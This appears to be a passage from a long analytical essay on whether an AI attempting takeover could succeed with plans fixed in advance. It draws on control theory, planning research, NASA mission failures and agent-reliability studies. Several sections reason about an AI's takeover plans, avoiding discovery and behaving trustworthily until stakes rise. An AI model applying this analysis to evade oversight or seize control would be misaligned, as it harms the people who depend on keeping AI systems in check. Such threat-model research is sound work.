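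None of these problems includes an opponent either. A rival who knew the planner would pack A and then B, and who could influence the size of A, would make it 0.6. The planner would then earn 10 instead of an average of 13. The order A, C, B earns 13 whatever the size of A, so it is the better fixed plan against such a rival. The two plans are equally good by the theorems' measure, which is the average alone. The theorems also don't cover systems that drift off course without continual correction, or planners who don't know what their actions will do.

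## Finding where action must wait for observation

Some systems drift off course unless somebody keeps correcting them. Planning can't replace observation in these systems, and engineers can calculate how much observation a task requires. In other systems the need for observation is less clear, because a planner can often write a short rule in advance that handles a huge number of possible surprises.

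### Errors that grow

The more a broom standing on end leans, the faster it falls. For a broom of ordinary length, the lean doubles about every fifth of a second. If someone lets go of it one millionth of a degree from vertical, the lean reaches about one degree after 20 doublings, or four seconds. Placing it a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten doublings, or two seconds.

If errors double at each step, a starting error e reaches size T after log₂(T/e) steps. Keeping the broom within one degree for a minute, or 300 doublings, would require a starting error below 10⁻⁹⁰ degrees and no later disturbance, even from someone breathing in the room. But a person who watches the broom and moves a hand beneath it can keep it up for minutes without measuring anything precisely.

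Defenders of simple plans have a good answer to this example, which is to hang the broom from a hook so that its lean shrinks without anyone watching it. The obstacles that line up parts on a conveyor belt help for a similar reason, because they make different situations converge, whereas an unstable system makes them diverge. A good planner would look for steps that make situations converge. Critics therefore have to argue that every promising route to the goal runs through at least one unstable system, and for longer than the planner's initial precision will last, not just that such systems exist.

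### How little observation is enough

Where a plan does have to keep something unstable under control, the *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum amount of observation. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, state it for a linear system in which any error grows by a factor λ at each step. A controller that receives R bits of information per step can keep the error within bounds if and only if

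R > log₂ |λ|

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the error doubles each step, λ is 2 and log₂ λ is 1, so the controller needs more than one bit per step.

Suppose the controller knows only that a trolley is somewhere on a 12-centimetre stretch of track, and the length of this stretch doubles at every step. Learning which half the trolley is in cuts the stretch to 6 centimetres, and the doubling brings it back to 12, so one bit per step is just enough to stop the uncertainty from growing. But if small disturbances add another centimetre each time, the stretch grows to 13 centimetres, then 14, and keeps growing without limit. If the controller instead learns which third the trolley is in, the stretch shrinks to 9 centimetres after one step, 7 after two, and eventually about 3.

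Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that if a controller receives one message per step from a fixed list, the shortest list that can stabilize an error that doubles each step has three messages. For an error that grows by a factor of *a*, the minimum number of messages is *a* rounded down, plus one. An error that grows by less than a factor of two therefore needs only two messages, or one bit.

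Observations can also fail to arrive. Minero and colleagues' result implies that if the error doubles with each missed observation, the average squared error grows without limit when the controller misses a quarter or more of its observations, even if those that arrive are perfect. This is because each miss multiplies the squared error by four.

The original theorem assumes that a sensor has measured the system perfectly and gives the amount of the measurement that must reach the controller. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend it to imperfect sensors in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* They show that the sensor must supply information about the unstable part of the system at least as fast as that part expands. If one error doubles at each step and another quadruples, the minimum is 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. If the sensor supplies less, no method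 of interpreting the observations or choosing actions can make up for it.

The limit is very low, though. A cheap camera delivers millions of bits per second, and an AI with any useful view of its work would usually exceed the limit easily. The theorem refutes the strong claim that better planning can make correction unnecessary, for any plan with a lasting unstable step. But it gives hardly any reason to expect that an AI which can observe its work would fail.

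Real projects are also not linear systems. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that in a linear system, the same formula covers holding the system at a point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere, but in a nonlinear system these are fundamentally different problems. The formula still works near a balance point if one treats the system as linear there, but nobody has a comparable formula for a company or a war.

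### What a bit of observation is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked a broader question, which is how much observation can improve on actions fixed in advance. They measured uncertainty by its *entropy*, the number of bits someone would need, on average, to describe which situation is the real one. Four equally likely positions of a dial have an entropy of 2 bits, and a known position has an entropy of 0. Their main result is

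ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

Here ΔH(closed) is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves when it observes the system first, ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible without observing, and I is the amount of information the controller gathers. Each bit of information can thus remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what fixed actions could remove. As *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) specifies, the bound applies to a single action, so over a long task the controller may need new information repeatedly.

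Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example works like the lock on the security robot's window. If the controller doesn't look first, neither leaving the state alone nor switching it reduces the uncertainty, so ΔH(open) is zero. If the two states are equally likely, looking supplies one bit of information, and the controller can then remove the one bit of uncertainty. They point out that the controller would need no information if it had an action that led to the same state from either one. The dial has such an action, and a fixed sequence of nine moves removes both bits of uncertainty about its position.

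Touchette and Lloyd also studied a chaotic system in which every available action increases uncertainty, so ΔH(open) is negative. Without observation, a controller can at best choose the action that increases uncertainty most slowly. If even that action adds one bit per step, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to keep uncertainty from growing, which agrees with the data-rate theorem. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* adds that a controller without observation also can't compensate in time for disturbances to its own actions.

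The bound doesn't fully support either side of the argument. It limits how much observation can help, so a critic can't treat feedback as a cure for every kind of ignorance. But it is measured in bits, and a single bit can matter a great deal. Learning that her airport has closed gives the traveller at most one bit, which may decide whether she reaches her meeting, while thousands of bits about the weather in another country might not help her.

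The main question for a particular plan is therefore how much fixed actions can accomplish and what must be left to observation. An action has to wait for observation when the planner can't distinguish between two situations that need different actions, and no earlier step can turn them into the same situation.

### A million cases and one rule

A planner can still try to decide everything in advance by writing down a response to every possible sequence of observations. Twenty yes-or-no observations in a row can turn out in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. At one response per second, writing the full list would take less than two weeks. With 40 observations, it would take about 35,000 years. A planner working a million times faster could handle only 20 more observations in the same two weeks.

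This is a strong argument against writing out complete lists, but few planners need them. A thermostat that checks a room 20 times a day can also get a million different sequences of readings, and it handles them all with one rule: turn on the heating if the room is below 20 degrees. The rule is short because most of the history is irrelevant, so if the room is warm at noon, it doesn't matter whether it was cold at nine.

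Short rules can also deal with events far outside the normal range. Kostina and colleagues designed one for an error that grows by less than a factor of two per step. In normal operation, the controller observes only which side of the target the system is on and pushes it the other way. Every so often, it uses an observation to check whether the system is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller enters an "emergency" mode in which it stops pushing and searches ever larger ranges until it finds the system again. The rule works even if disturbances have no maximum size, as long as very large ones are rare enough.

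So the number of branches doesn't by itself show that someone has to think during the work. A critic also has to show that no short rule covers the responses the cases need. This is often plausible when the plan faces an opponent who knows the rule, but less plausible when all the possible disturbances have the same remedy.

Whether fixing such a rule in advance counts as planning or adaptive execution depends on how much the rule leaves undecided. The thermostat's rule is a compact contingent plan, because its designer foresaw every reading that matters and the device needs no judgement to apply it. By contrast, "if the route is blocked, find another" covers every blockage only because it leaves the choice of route to whoever reaches the roadblock. The planner has planned to adapt, but still needs someone on the spot who can work out a new route.

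There are many rules between these two. The controller with an emergency mode doesn't have to identify the cause of a disturbance, but it works only because somebody knew in advance which quantity could go wrong and how fast. A rule can handle an unforeseen cause if the cause affects something the rule already measures. If the traveller's rule is "take a taxi whenever you are more than 15 minutes behind schedule", it will cover delays she didn't foresee, but it won't help if she arrives on time at the wrong airport.

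Supporters of better planning can therefore still defend much of their claim. A plan made of a few excellent rules still depends on execution, but more on reliable sensors and quick responses than on brilliant improvisation.

### Planning again after every surprise

Computer scientists have tested the opposite approach, which is to plan very little for surprises and make a new plan when one occurs. In 2004, the first international competition for planning under uncertainty gave each program a series of problems in which actions sometimes had unwanted results. A server sent the program the current situation, the program chose an action, and the server replied with the outcome. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the winning program, which ignored the probabilities that most entrants reasoned about.

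FF-Replan replaced each uncertain action with one that always had its most likely result. It used an existing program, FF, to find a plan for this simplified world, and followed the plan until something unexpected happened. Then it planned again from the new situation. It did especially well on problems about stacking blocks and delivering boxes, where a failed action wasted a move or two but did no lasting harm.

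Yoon and colleagues also tested a later version on the problems from the 2006 competition. It planned optimistically, as though it could choose which of its possible results each action would have. Yet it had the best success rate on five of the nine types of problem and was never worse than second. They were surprised that such a crude method did so well, and hoped that others would soon beat it.

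These results support adaptive execution less directly than they seem to. Every entrant could observe the situation after every move, so the competition compared programs that prepared for surprises with FF-Replan, which dealt with them afterwards. It did not test replanning against a plan fixed in advance. Yoon and colleagues think much of FF-Replan's advantage came from speed, because programs that reason about probabilities struggled with large problems. A planner with far more computing power might not have this difficulty. Still, the results show that someone who can see what went wrong, and has time to recover, may do very well with a poor model of what could go wrong.

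FF-Replan did badly when an early action could make the goal unreachable. In one type of problem from 2004, for example, blocks could explode. The first version left explosions out of its plans because they weren't the most likely result, and the later version planned as if it could choose whether a block exploded. In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiébaux (2007) identified which features of a problem make this kind of planner do worse than one that takes probabilities into account.

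*Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) states the conditions for such problems in plain language. There must be more than one way to the goal, and the planner's choices must affect which one it follows. There must also be a dead end, a situation from which the goal can't be reached, and some choice along the way must make reaching it less likely. The riskier option must also have a chance of succeeding. Foresight doesn't help if the worst that can happen is that a block falls on the table, which isn't a dead end, or if the dead end is equally likely whatever the planner does.

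Little and Thiébaux illustrate this with a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If he calls out, someone will certainly put the ladder back. If he climbs down without it, he has a 40 percent chance of falling and breaking his neck. A planner that considers only the most likely result of each action chooses climbing because it takes fewer steps. It can replan after a failure, but replanning cannot help if the fall kills him.

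The roof example illustrates what planning can do that adaptation can't. The climber can work out that he should call for help without observing anything, and reacting skillfully won't save him once he has fallen. A planner with limited time to think should therefore spend most of it on the steps that nobody can undo. For the other steps, it may be enough to plan roughly and monitor what happens.

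Engineers who plan for robots have to combine several approaches, each with drawbacks. In *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux use the example of a rover that must drive, dig and take measurements while its wheels slip and its instruments sometimes fail. Replanning takes processing power and may lead to dead ends or missed opportunities. Holding back extra time and energy is wasteful. They call fixed plans that work in every case "difficult & limited", and plans with a branch for each case "very difficult".

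### Long plans in a chaotic world

Some critics of takeover arguments think that the need for observation removes much of a superintelligence's advantage. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made the best-known version of this argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accept that future AIs may far surpass people at processing information, but doubt that this would help much with strategies that take years to play out.

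Barak and Edelman start from forecasting. Tomorrow's weather depends on many details, and a sophisticated model predicts it much better than a rule of thumb. As the forecast reaches further ahead, small errors grow and the sophisticated model loses its advantage. Eventually nobody can do better than quote the average for the season, which takes little skill. They expect the same pattern wherever many people interact over a long time. They claim only that society is similarly sensitive to small differences, not that it is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

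If so, intelligence should be most valuable for plans of medium length. A plan that depends on a long sequence of moves and countermoves, which they call "three-dimensional chess", would fail in the real world because the planner couldn't foresee the countermoves. They conclude that an AI engineer, whose work people can test when it is finished, would have a much greater advantage over humans than an AI chief executive. They also point out that an AI with long-term plans would face opponents who have excellent AI tools to help with short tasks.

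Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests as evidence. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored 1.2 above. If information processing were the key to long-term leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect executives to come from the top 0.1 percent.

One AI safety researcher who replied to them thought this evidence was nearly worthless. The researcher argued that good executives are quite clever but also need experience and several other abilities that test scores don't capture, and that companies may not choose the best candidates. This seems right. The differences between Swedish executives and Swedish doctors are tiny compared with the difference between either group and a superintelligence, so they are little evidence of what would happen that far outside the human range.

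The most important reply came from another reader, who pointed out that the standard results about chaotic systems apply when the system stays within a limited range. The weather keeps returning to the same kinds of days, so after a few weeks it makes no difference where it started. Resources and technology, however, have grown for centuries without settling into a fixed pattern, and whoever gets ahead may stay ahead. If one company grows by 10 percent a year and an equally large one by 5 percent, the first will be about ten times as large after 50 years, even if nobody can forecast what either will be selling by then.

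Barak answered that the future has a predictable part and a chaotic part. Simple methods already capture the predictable part, such as a long-term growth trend, and in the long run the rest is noise that no method can predict. He added that complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise than simple ones. The other reader replied that processes on many timescales influence one another, so a planner can begin with the slow ones and work back to what they require today.

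Both have a point, but they are partly talking about different abilities. Barak and Edelman show that forecasting a distant event is hard, and their opponent shows that an agent can improve its distant position without forecasting it. Levinstein and Rushing's chess player does this when she takes control of the centre. The company that grows by 10 percent makes thousands of decisions, sees the results of most of them within months and corrects the bad ones, rather than following a 50-year plan. An AI that gained power in this way would adapt constantly, using the short-term skills in which Barak and Edelman expect AIs to excel.

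The safety researcher made a similar point about long-term planning. Much of what looks like long-term strategy consists of short pieces of reasoning about a long-term question, such as comparing two options or looking for a flaw in a proposal. An AI could learn to do these well from tasks with quick feedback. Barak and Edelman also argue that AIs will find long-term strategy itself hard to learn. If an AI is rewarded only at the end of a task, and each step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, it will complete a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts, so it will have few successes to learn from. In chess, it can go back to an earlier position and try something else, which the real world doesn't allow. But most long tasks give some indication of progress along the way, so an AI seldom has to wait until the end to learn anything.

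The researcher agreed with more of the essay than one might expect from someone who puts the chance of disaster at roughly 10 to 20 percent. Both sides think AIs will have their greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks, and both doubt that a single AI will outwit humanity with an incomprehensible master plan. The researcher worries about a world that relies on AIs for most of its work, including keeping other AIs in check. If many of those AIs didn't share human aims, people could lose control even if none of them were exceptional long-term planners.

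Barak and Edelman's argument is also weaker against simple plans than against elaborate ones, because a plan that works under any conditions doesn't depend on predicting them. The essay gives good reasons to doubt that an AI could predict how people will respond to its tenth move, but a three-move plan doesn't require that prediction.

### Steps that nobody has tried

The objection that an AI can't compute every step in advance applies to short plans too. *The bullseye framework* raises it about plans that rely on making something physically new. Its author, a computational physicist, thinks simulations will probably not be accurate enough to replace extensive trial and error. The author doesn't claim expertise in machine learning, but their opinion counts for more here because the objection is about simulating matter.

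A critic of the post replied that people often do things they can't calculate, because they rarely need an exact answer. For example, a demolition crew can reliably bring down a building without being able to predict where each brick will land. The critic argued that the world is full of regularities that make rough predictions good enough, and that a more intelligent agent should find more of them. In the critic's view, extra intelligence stops being useful only in very restricted settings like noughts and crosses, where a player can learn a perfect strategy.

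This reply shows that a plan can work even if the simulation behind it is inexact. It is less convincing about steps that no one has tried before, because the demolition crew knows from many earlier demolitions which rough predictions to trust.

The value of observation during a project depends on how good the planner's theory is. Suppose a project has ten new steps, and the theory narrows each step to two equally likely methods, only one of which works. A fixed plan has to guess right ten times, so it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who can see whether each step has worked, and try the other method if it hasn't, always succeeds and needs only 15 tries on average. If a better theory picks the right method for each step 95 percent of the time, the fixed plan succeeds 60 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent, the fixed plan succeeds 95 percent of the time, so observation can raise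 its success rate by only about 5 percentage points.

The physicist and the critic therefore disagree mainly about how close to 99.5 percent a superintelligence's theories would come on the hardest steps. Neither has measured this, and the answer surely varies from step to step. The calculation also assumes, like the one about repeated requests in Oakland, that a failed try does no harm.

The AI could run its trials before committing to the rest of the plan. It would then know which methods worked and could include those steps in a fixed plan. But the experiments would still delay it and could still lead to its discovery.

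## Checking whether the plan can be repaired after it starts

Engineers who plan space missions spend years working out what could go wrong, and they seldom get a second try. They can't go to a spacecraft to repair it, so anything a repair requires must already be on board or be sent by radio. NASA's record therefore gives a good idea of how far preparation can make up for not being able to reach the spacecraft.

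### Viking 1 and the misplaced update

The Viking 1 lander reached Mars in July 1976. Its main mission ended that November, but it kept sending pictures and weather reports, and NASA expected to hear from it until 1994. Its computer could accept new software by radio. Yudkowsky points out in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that the designers had foreseen that something might need fixing after launch, without knowing what.

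By January 1982, three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity. Mudgway (1983) reports in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* that, after experts reviewed the problem, the team decided to discharge the batteries to a set voltage instead of for a fixed time. The new instructions, which engineers sent on 19 November, overwrote the data that kept the lander's main antenna pointing at Earth, and the lander never transmitted again.

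The engineers soon worked out what had happened, but they had to send the correction to an antenna that was now pointing the wrong way. In its seventh year on Mars, Viking 1 had much less redundancy than when it landed. One of its two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna. NASA had also switched off the last of the orbiters that once relayed the lander's data.

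The lander did have one more backup. A year earlier, an engineer had worried that the remaining receiver might fail too, so the team programmed the lander to transmit on its own if it received nothing for about two months. But the lander could transmit to Earth only through the main antenna, so this backup depended on the same pointing data. Engineers listened for the automatic signal in February 1983 and heard nothing.

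They also tried to reach the lander by calculating where its antenna had probably turned. Their transmitter should have been powerful enough even if the antenna pointed well away from Earth. But three sets of commands in December were useless because someone had left out a required sequence of bits. Operators also entered commands by hand, at two minutes each, until programmers wrote software that could send 30 every 20 minutes. NASA stopped trying to reach the lander in March.

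Building the lander to accept updates may still have been the right choice. It had already worked for six years after its main mission, and the batteries might soon have ended its work anyway. But each repair carries some risk, and small risks add up over many repairs, as they did with Oakland's clearances. A repair is worth making when the fault is more dangerous than the change, which was probably true of the batteries. A protected copy of the pointing data might have saved the lander, if someone had foreseen the need for one.

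### Mars Observer and the leaking valves

Mars Observer, which NASA launched in September 1992, had a defence against losing contact in this way. When its software detected serious trouble, the spacecraft entered a "contingency mode", turning its solar panels towards the Sun and switching to an antenna that needed less precise aiming. Navigation software problems triggered this mode five times on the way to Mars, and the mode worked properly.

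Contact with Mars Observer ended on 21 August 1993 while the spacecraft was pressurising its fuel tanks, three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) considered about 60 explanations. The board had no wreckage to examine and no data from the moment of failure, so it could name only a most probable cause.

The main engines burned two liquids that ignite on contact, a fuel and an oxidizer. The board thought that during the 11-month flight, some oxidizer had leaked backwards through two valves and condensed in cold pipes. When the spacecraft released helium to pressurise the tanks, the gas would have pushed the oxidizer into the fuel line, where it would have ignited with the fuel and burst the pipe. The escaping gas would then have made the spacecraft spin too fast to charge its batteries or communicate with Earth.

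The board calculated that burning only 0.02 grams of oxidizer with the fuel could heat a centimetre of the titanium pipe by 500°C, and the metal loses nearly all its strength above that temperature. It estimated that one or two grams could have leaked through even if both valves were working normally. The designers had placed valves from different manufacturers one behind the other so that the second would hold if the first failed, but long exposure to the oxidizer could make both fail.

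Engineers trusted the valves because they had worked in satellites orbiting Earth, where they didn't have to prevent leaks for months. Mars Observer's managers originally planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. According to *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, they postponed this until the spacecraft neared Mars because early pressurisation had caused problems on other missions. This precaution left 11 months for a leak to develop.

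Yudkowsky is right that no test on Earth could have exactly reproduced 11 months of leakage without gravity, but an inexact test would have revealed a lot. After the loss, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, tested identical valves on the ground for a few hundred hours and found a surprising amount of leakage. A better planner might have ordered that test when the schedule changed. In this respect, the case supports people who expect better planning to prevent failures.

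Even so, the test would not have settled whether the leak was dangerous. When researchers mixed the two liquids in similar pipes, most trials produced no pressure surge, but one produced a very large surge. The board also couldn't rule out a faulty pressure regulator, a part shot out of an explosive valve, or a short circuit. The mission's planners would have had to investigate all of these, along with many other possibilities that turned out not to matter.

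The board had no data because the spacecraft had turned off its transmitter for the operation, to protect it from the shock of the explosive valves. The board criticised this decision and the use of long, prewritten command sequences. It thought going step by step, with the transmitter on, might have let engineers detect and correct a fault. This is plausible for a slow failure, but a pipe could have burst within milliseconds, and a signal took 19 minutes to reach Earth. In that case the engineers would have learned the cause, but too late to prevent the damage.

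The contingency mode may have made things worse. Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* explains that a rapid spin would have triggered this mode and interrupted the stored commands, including the one to turn the transmitter back on. Engineers later tried to activate a separate small beacon, but their earlier command to enter "safe mode" had probably blocked it. They did not realise that the beacon couldn't operate in that mode.

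### Webb's 344 single points of failure

The James Webb Space Telescope was too big to fit in its rocket unless folded, so it had to unfold in space. Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021) quotes Thomas Zurbuchen, then NASA's head of science, as saying that the telescope had 344 single points of failure (things that each had to work for the mission to succeed), about three times as many as a Mars landing. If they were independent and equally reliable, each would need a 99.97 percent chance of working for the mission to have a 90 percent chance of succeeding.

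More than half of the 344 involved the 178 devices that held folded parts in place until an electric current released them. In *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, Kalia, Evans and colleagues (2022) used conservative assumptions to estimate that each device was 99.94 to 99.96 percent reliable. If the devices fail independently, the chance that all 178 work is between 90 and 93 percent. They all worked in space, but that is weak evidence for the estimate, because one success would also be unsurprising if the chance had been 50 percent.

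Webb's history on the ground is more informative, because NASA had many chances to find and repair mistakes there before the telescope's only chance to unfold in space. Engineers damaged its propulsion valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent, and dozens of screws came loose from the sunshield during vibration tests. According to Kalia and colleagues, a review blamed human errors for $600 million in costs and 18 months of delay. In late 2019 a release device failed in testing, so its supplier redesigned it. The engineers also found that the supplier had estimated the device's reliability without using data from tests or earlier missions.

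The sunshield had no room for backup release devices, so all 107 release devices had to work, but NASA's controllers could decide when to start each step. NASA's *With Webb's Mid-Booms Extended, Sunshield Takes Shape* (2021) describes how they paused when switches failed to confirm that the sunshield's cover had rolled up. They went ahead because readings from a temperature sensor and gyroscopes were consistent with the cover having moved. A program that waited for the switches would never have continued, while one that ignored them would have continued even if the cover had been stuck.

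Before launch, someone could have written a rule for consulting the other sensors. But the controllers didn't need one for this fault, because they had rehearsed a general response to unexpected readings, which was to stop, assess the situation and make a plan.

The Webb team paused again before tightening the sunshield, to study the power supply and some motors that were warmer than they liked. NASA's *Webb Team Moving Forward With Sunshield Tensioning* reports that they adjusted the power system and turned the telescope to cool the motors. In Spaceflight Now's *NASA resumes Webb deployments after pausing for weekend*, an engineer said that the observatory "was never in danger". The pauses were therefore precautions and don't prove that intervention saved Webb. The team could take them because NASA had designed the telescope to wait safely between steps.

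### Curiosity's landing

The Curiosity rover couldn't wait for instructions when it landed on Mars in August 2012. Its signals took 13.8 minutes to reach Earth, while the descent from the top of the atmosphere to the ground took about seven, according to Spaceflight Now. By the time controllers learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the surface for almost seven minutes.

NASA therefore had the spacecraft make its own corrections. In *NASA's Curiosity Lands On Red Planet*, Palca (2012) reports that controllers cut their command link before the craft entered the atmosphere and began to steer itself. Air & Space's *Awaiting Curiosity's Fate* describes how the craft relied on radar measurements of its height and speed to time its rockets.

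This was a contingent plan, because engineers had decided beforehand what to measure and how the craft should respond. The craft could correct an error in its height or speed without identifying the cause, but it couldn't generate a new landing plan if its parachute tore. Its success is good evidence that prewritten rules can replace human control when engineers know which quantities matter, but little evidence of how a machine would handle problems its designers hadn't imagined.

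Curiosity also sent signals during its descent, as JPL's *Curiosity Rover Just Hours from Mars Landing* (2012) explained beforehand. Controllers couldn't use them to save the rover, but if it had crashed, the signals might have helped engineers design the next one.

### When the means of repair fails

A defender of a plan may say the planner has allowed for failures. This can mean very different things, each with a different weakness.

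| What the planner has prepared | Example | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| A response to a particular failure | Viking 1's automatic transmission, in case its receiver failed | Another fault causes the same trouble, as when the antenna pointed the wrong way |
| A response to a class of failures | Curiosity's corrections to its height and speed, whatever had disturbed them | The fault doesn't affect anything the craft measures, or is too large to correct |
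| A general means of repair | Viking 1's software updates, and Webb's pauses under human control | The fault disables the means of repair, or does its damage before anyone can respond |

General means of repair are the most useful against surprises, but they are also the easiest to overrate, because a fault can disable them too. Suppose a plan has a 20 percent chance of a serious fault, and a repair fixes nine faults out of ten. The plan then fails 2 percent of the time. If one fault in four also disables the means of repair, the plan fails 6.5 percent of the time, and it would still fail 5 percent of the time even if the repair always worked when available.

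So a planner should ask what happens if the repair mechanism fails. A backup can help, but the same fault might disable it too. The planner should also ask whether a bad repair can be undone, and whether the situation will stay stable while someone works out what to do. A spacecraft falling through the Martian atmosphere cannot wait between steps the way Webb could.

### Projects with one try

Yudkowsky concludes from Viking 1 and Mars Observer that planning reduces the danger of a project that allows only one try but doesn't remove it. He compares software updates to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. A spacecraft that accepts updates is still out of reach, so engineers can't repair it if the update mechanism breaks. In his view, good engineers succeed because they take such dangers seriously and choose straightforward projects.

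He also points out that a project can have only one try overall even if many of its parts allow several. French soldiers could lose a skirmish with German soldiers in 1940 and fight another, but once France had fallen, it couldn't go back and extend its border forts. French commanders had expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, leaving them time to move troops there. They could observe the invasion as it happened, but the Germans got through too quickly for them to respond in time.

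Having one try doesn't by itself make success unlikely. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that the Germans also had one try at getting past the forts, and their plan worked. The chance of failure depends on the difficulty of the project and the quality of the preparation, while the number of tries determines what happens after a failure. The same applies to an AI attempting takeover, if it has only one try.

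The main objection in the comments is that lessons from earlier, safer trials can carry over. Yudkowsky, who is mostly concerned with people building a superintelligence, argues that they can safely experiment only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that a more powerful AI may behave differently. One commenter replied that the disagreement must be about how much carries over, and that the essay's examples can't settle this. Another defended Yudkowsky, saying he had never denied that people can learn from experiments and had denied only that they would learn enough.

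Yudkowsky himself says that experience with earlier probes helped Mars Observer come close to succeeding. How informative a trial is depends on whether it differs from the real attempt in ways that affect the result. Webb's vibration tests were useful because they shook the screws much as a launch would. Satellites that used Mars Observer's valves also provided real experience, but they didn't test whether the valves could hold back the oxidizer for 11 months.

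Trials are especially hard to interpret when they involve someone who might behave differently when more is at stake. Yudkowsky gives the example of lending a person ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. A record of repaying small loans would be weak evidence, because a thief might well wait for the billion.

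## Checking whether the planner can also execute

Engineers planned Curiosity's landing, and a machine carried out the plan. An AI that works on a long task by itself has to both plan and execute. It is usually an *agent*, a language model connected to software called a *harness*. The harness repeatedly prompts the model for an action, performs the action with tools such as a web browser, and returns the result to the model. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well agents plan and how well they execute, sometimes separately.

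### Adding up numbers from a list

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that required no planning. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and give the new total. The sequence of words was the plan, and the list contained all the knowledge the model needed, so any mistake was a mistake in execution.

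They began with a formula for how small error rates limit long tasks. By the product rule for independent steps, a model that gets each one right with probability p, and never corrects a mistake, completes H of them with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9 percent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. This improvement of less than one percentage point hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it lets the model handle tasks ten times as long. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues think short tests make AI progress look slower than it is.

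In the experiment, all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. By the formula, a model with constant accuracy would have to get at least one step in 22 wrong to fall that far so soon. Qwen3-32B started out far more accurate than that, so its accuracy must have dropped as the task went on.

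Part of the reason was that the model had more and more text to read. To look for other causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers their history contained, the more new mistakes they made. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suspect that it comes from training a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, because another error is quite likely after a series of errors. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

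Self-conditioning would be a serious weakness in an agent that has to repair a plan, since it makes the agent less reliable just after something has gone wrong. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had been further trained to reason before answering. At turn 100, they were as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning or check their answers did not remove the effect, but deleting the earlier answers did reduce it. The reasoning models never referred back to their old answers in their written reasoning, so they may have avoided the effect by ignoring their mistakes rather than by correcting them.

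Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six. GPT-5, which reasoned first, reached 2,176, while Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

Those were the leading models of 2025, and the figures no longer describe what AI can do. Within months, other researchers got a small model through a million moves of a puzzle by splitting up the work and taking votes, and models released since then complete much longer and more varied tasks. The experiment still established that a model can fail to carry out a plan even with a correct plan and all the necessary knowledge.

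The experiment tested only one kind of execution failure, slips in carrying out a known action. Nothing unexpected happened, no belief was false and nobody interfered. A planner that can write computer programs could avoid these slips by having a program do the adding. Sinha and colleagues accept this, but point out that many steps in real work are too vague to leave to a program. Since the models executed better when they reasoned more, the experiment gives no reason to expect that a much better reasoner would execute as badly as Qwen3-32B did.

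### Do agents have a half-life?

We can apply the same formula to minutes of work instead of steps. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to agents. An agent's *time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

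Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a simple model with a constant *hazard rate* fitted METR's early results. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task if it has not failed already. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, so one that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

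The model also predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon is ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80 percent horizon was 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord thought was close enough given the noise in the data.

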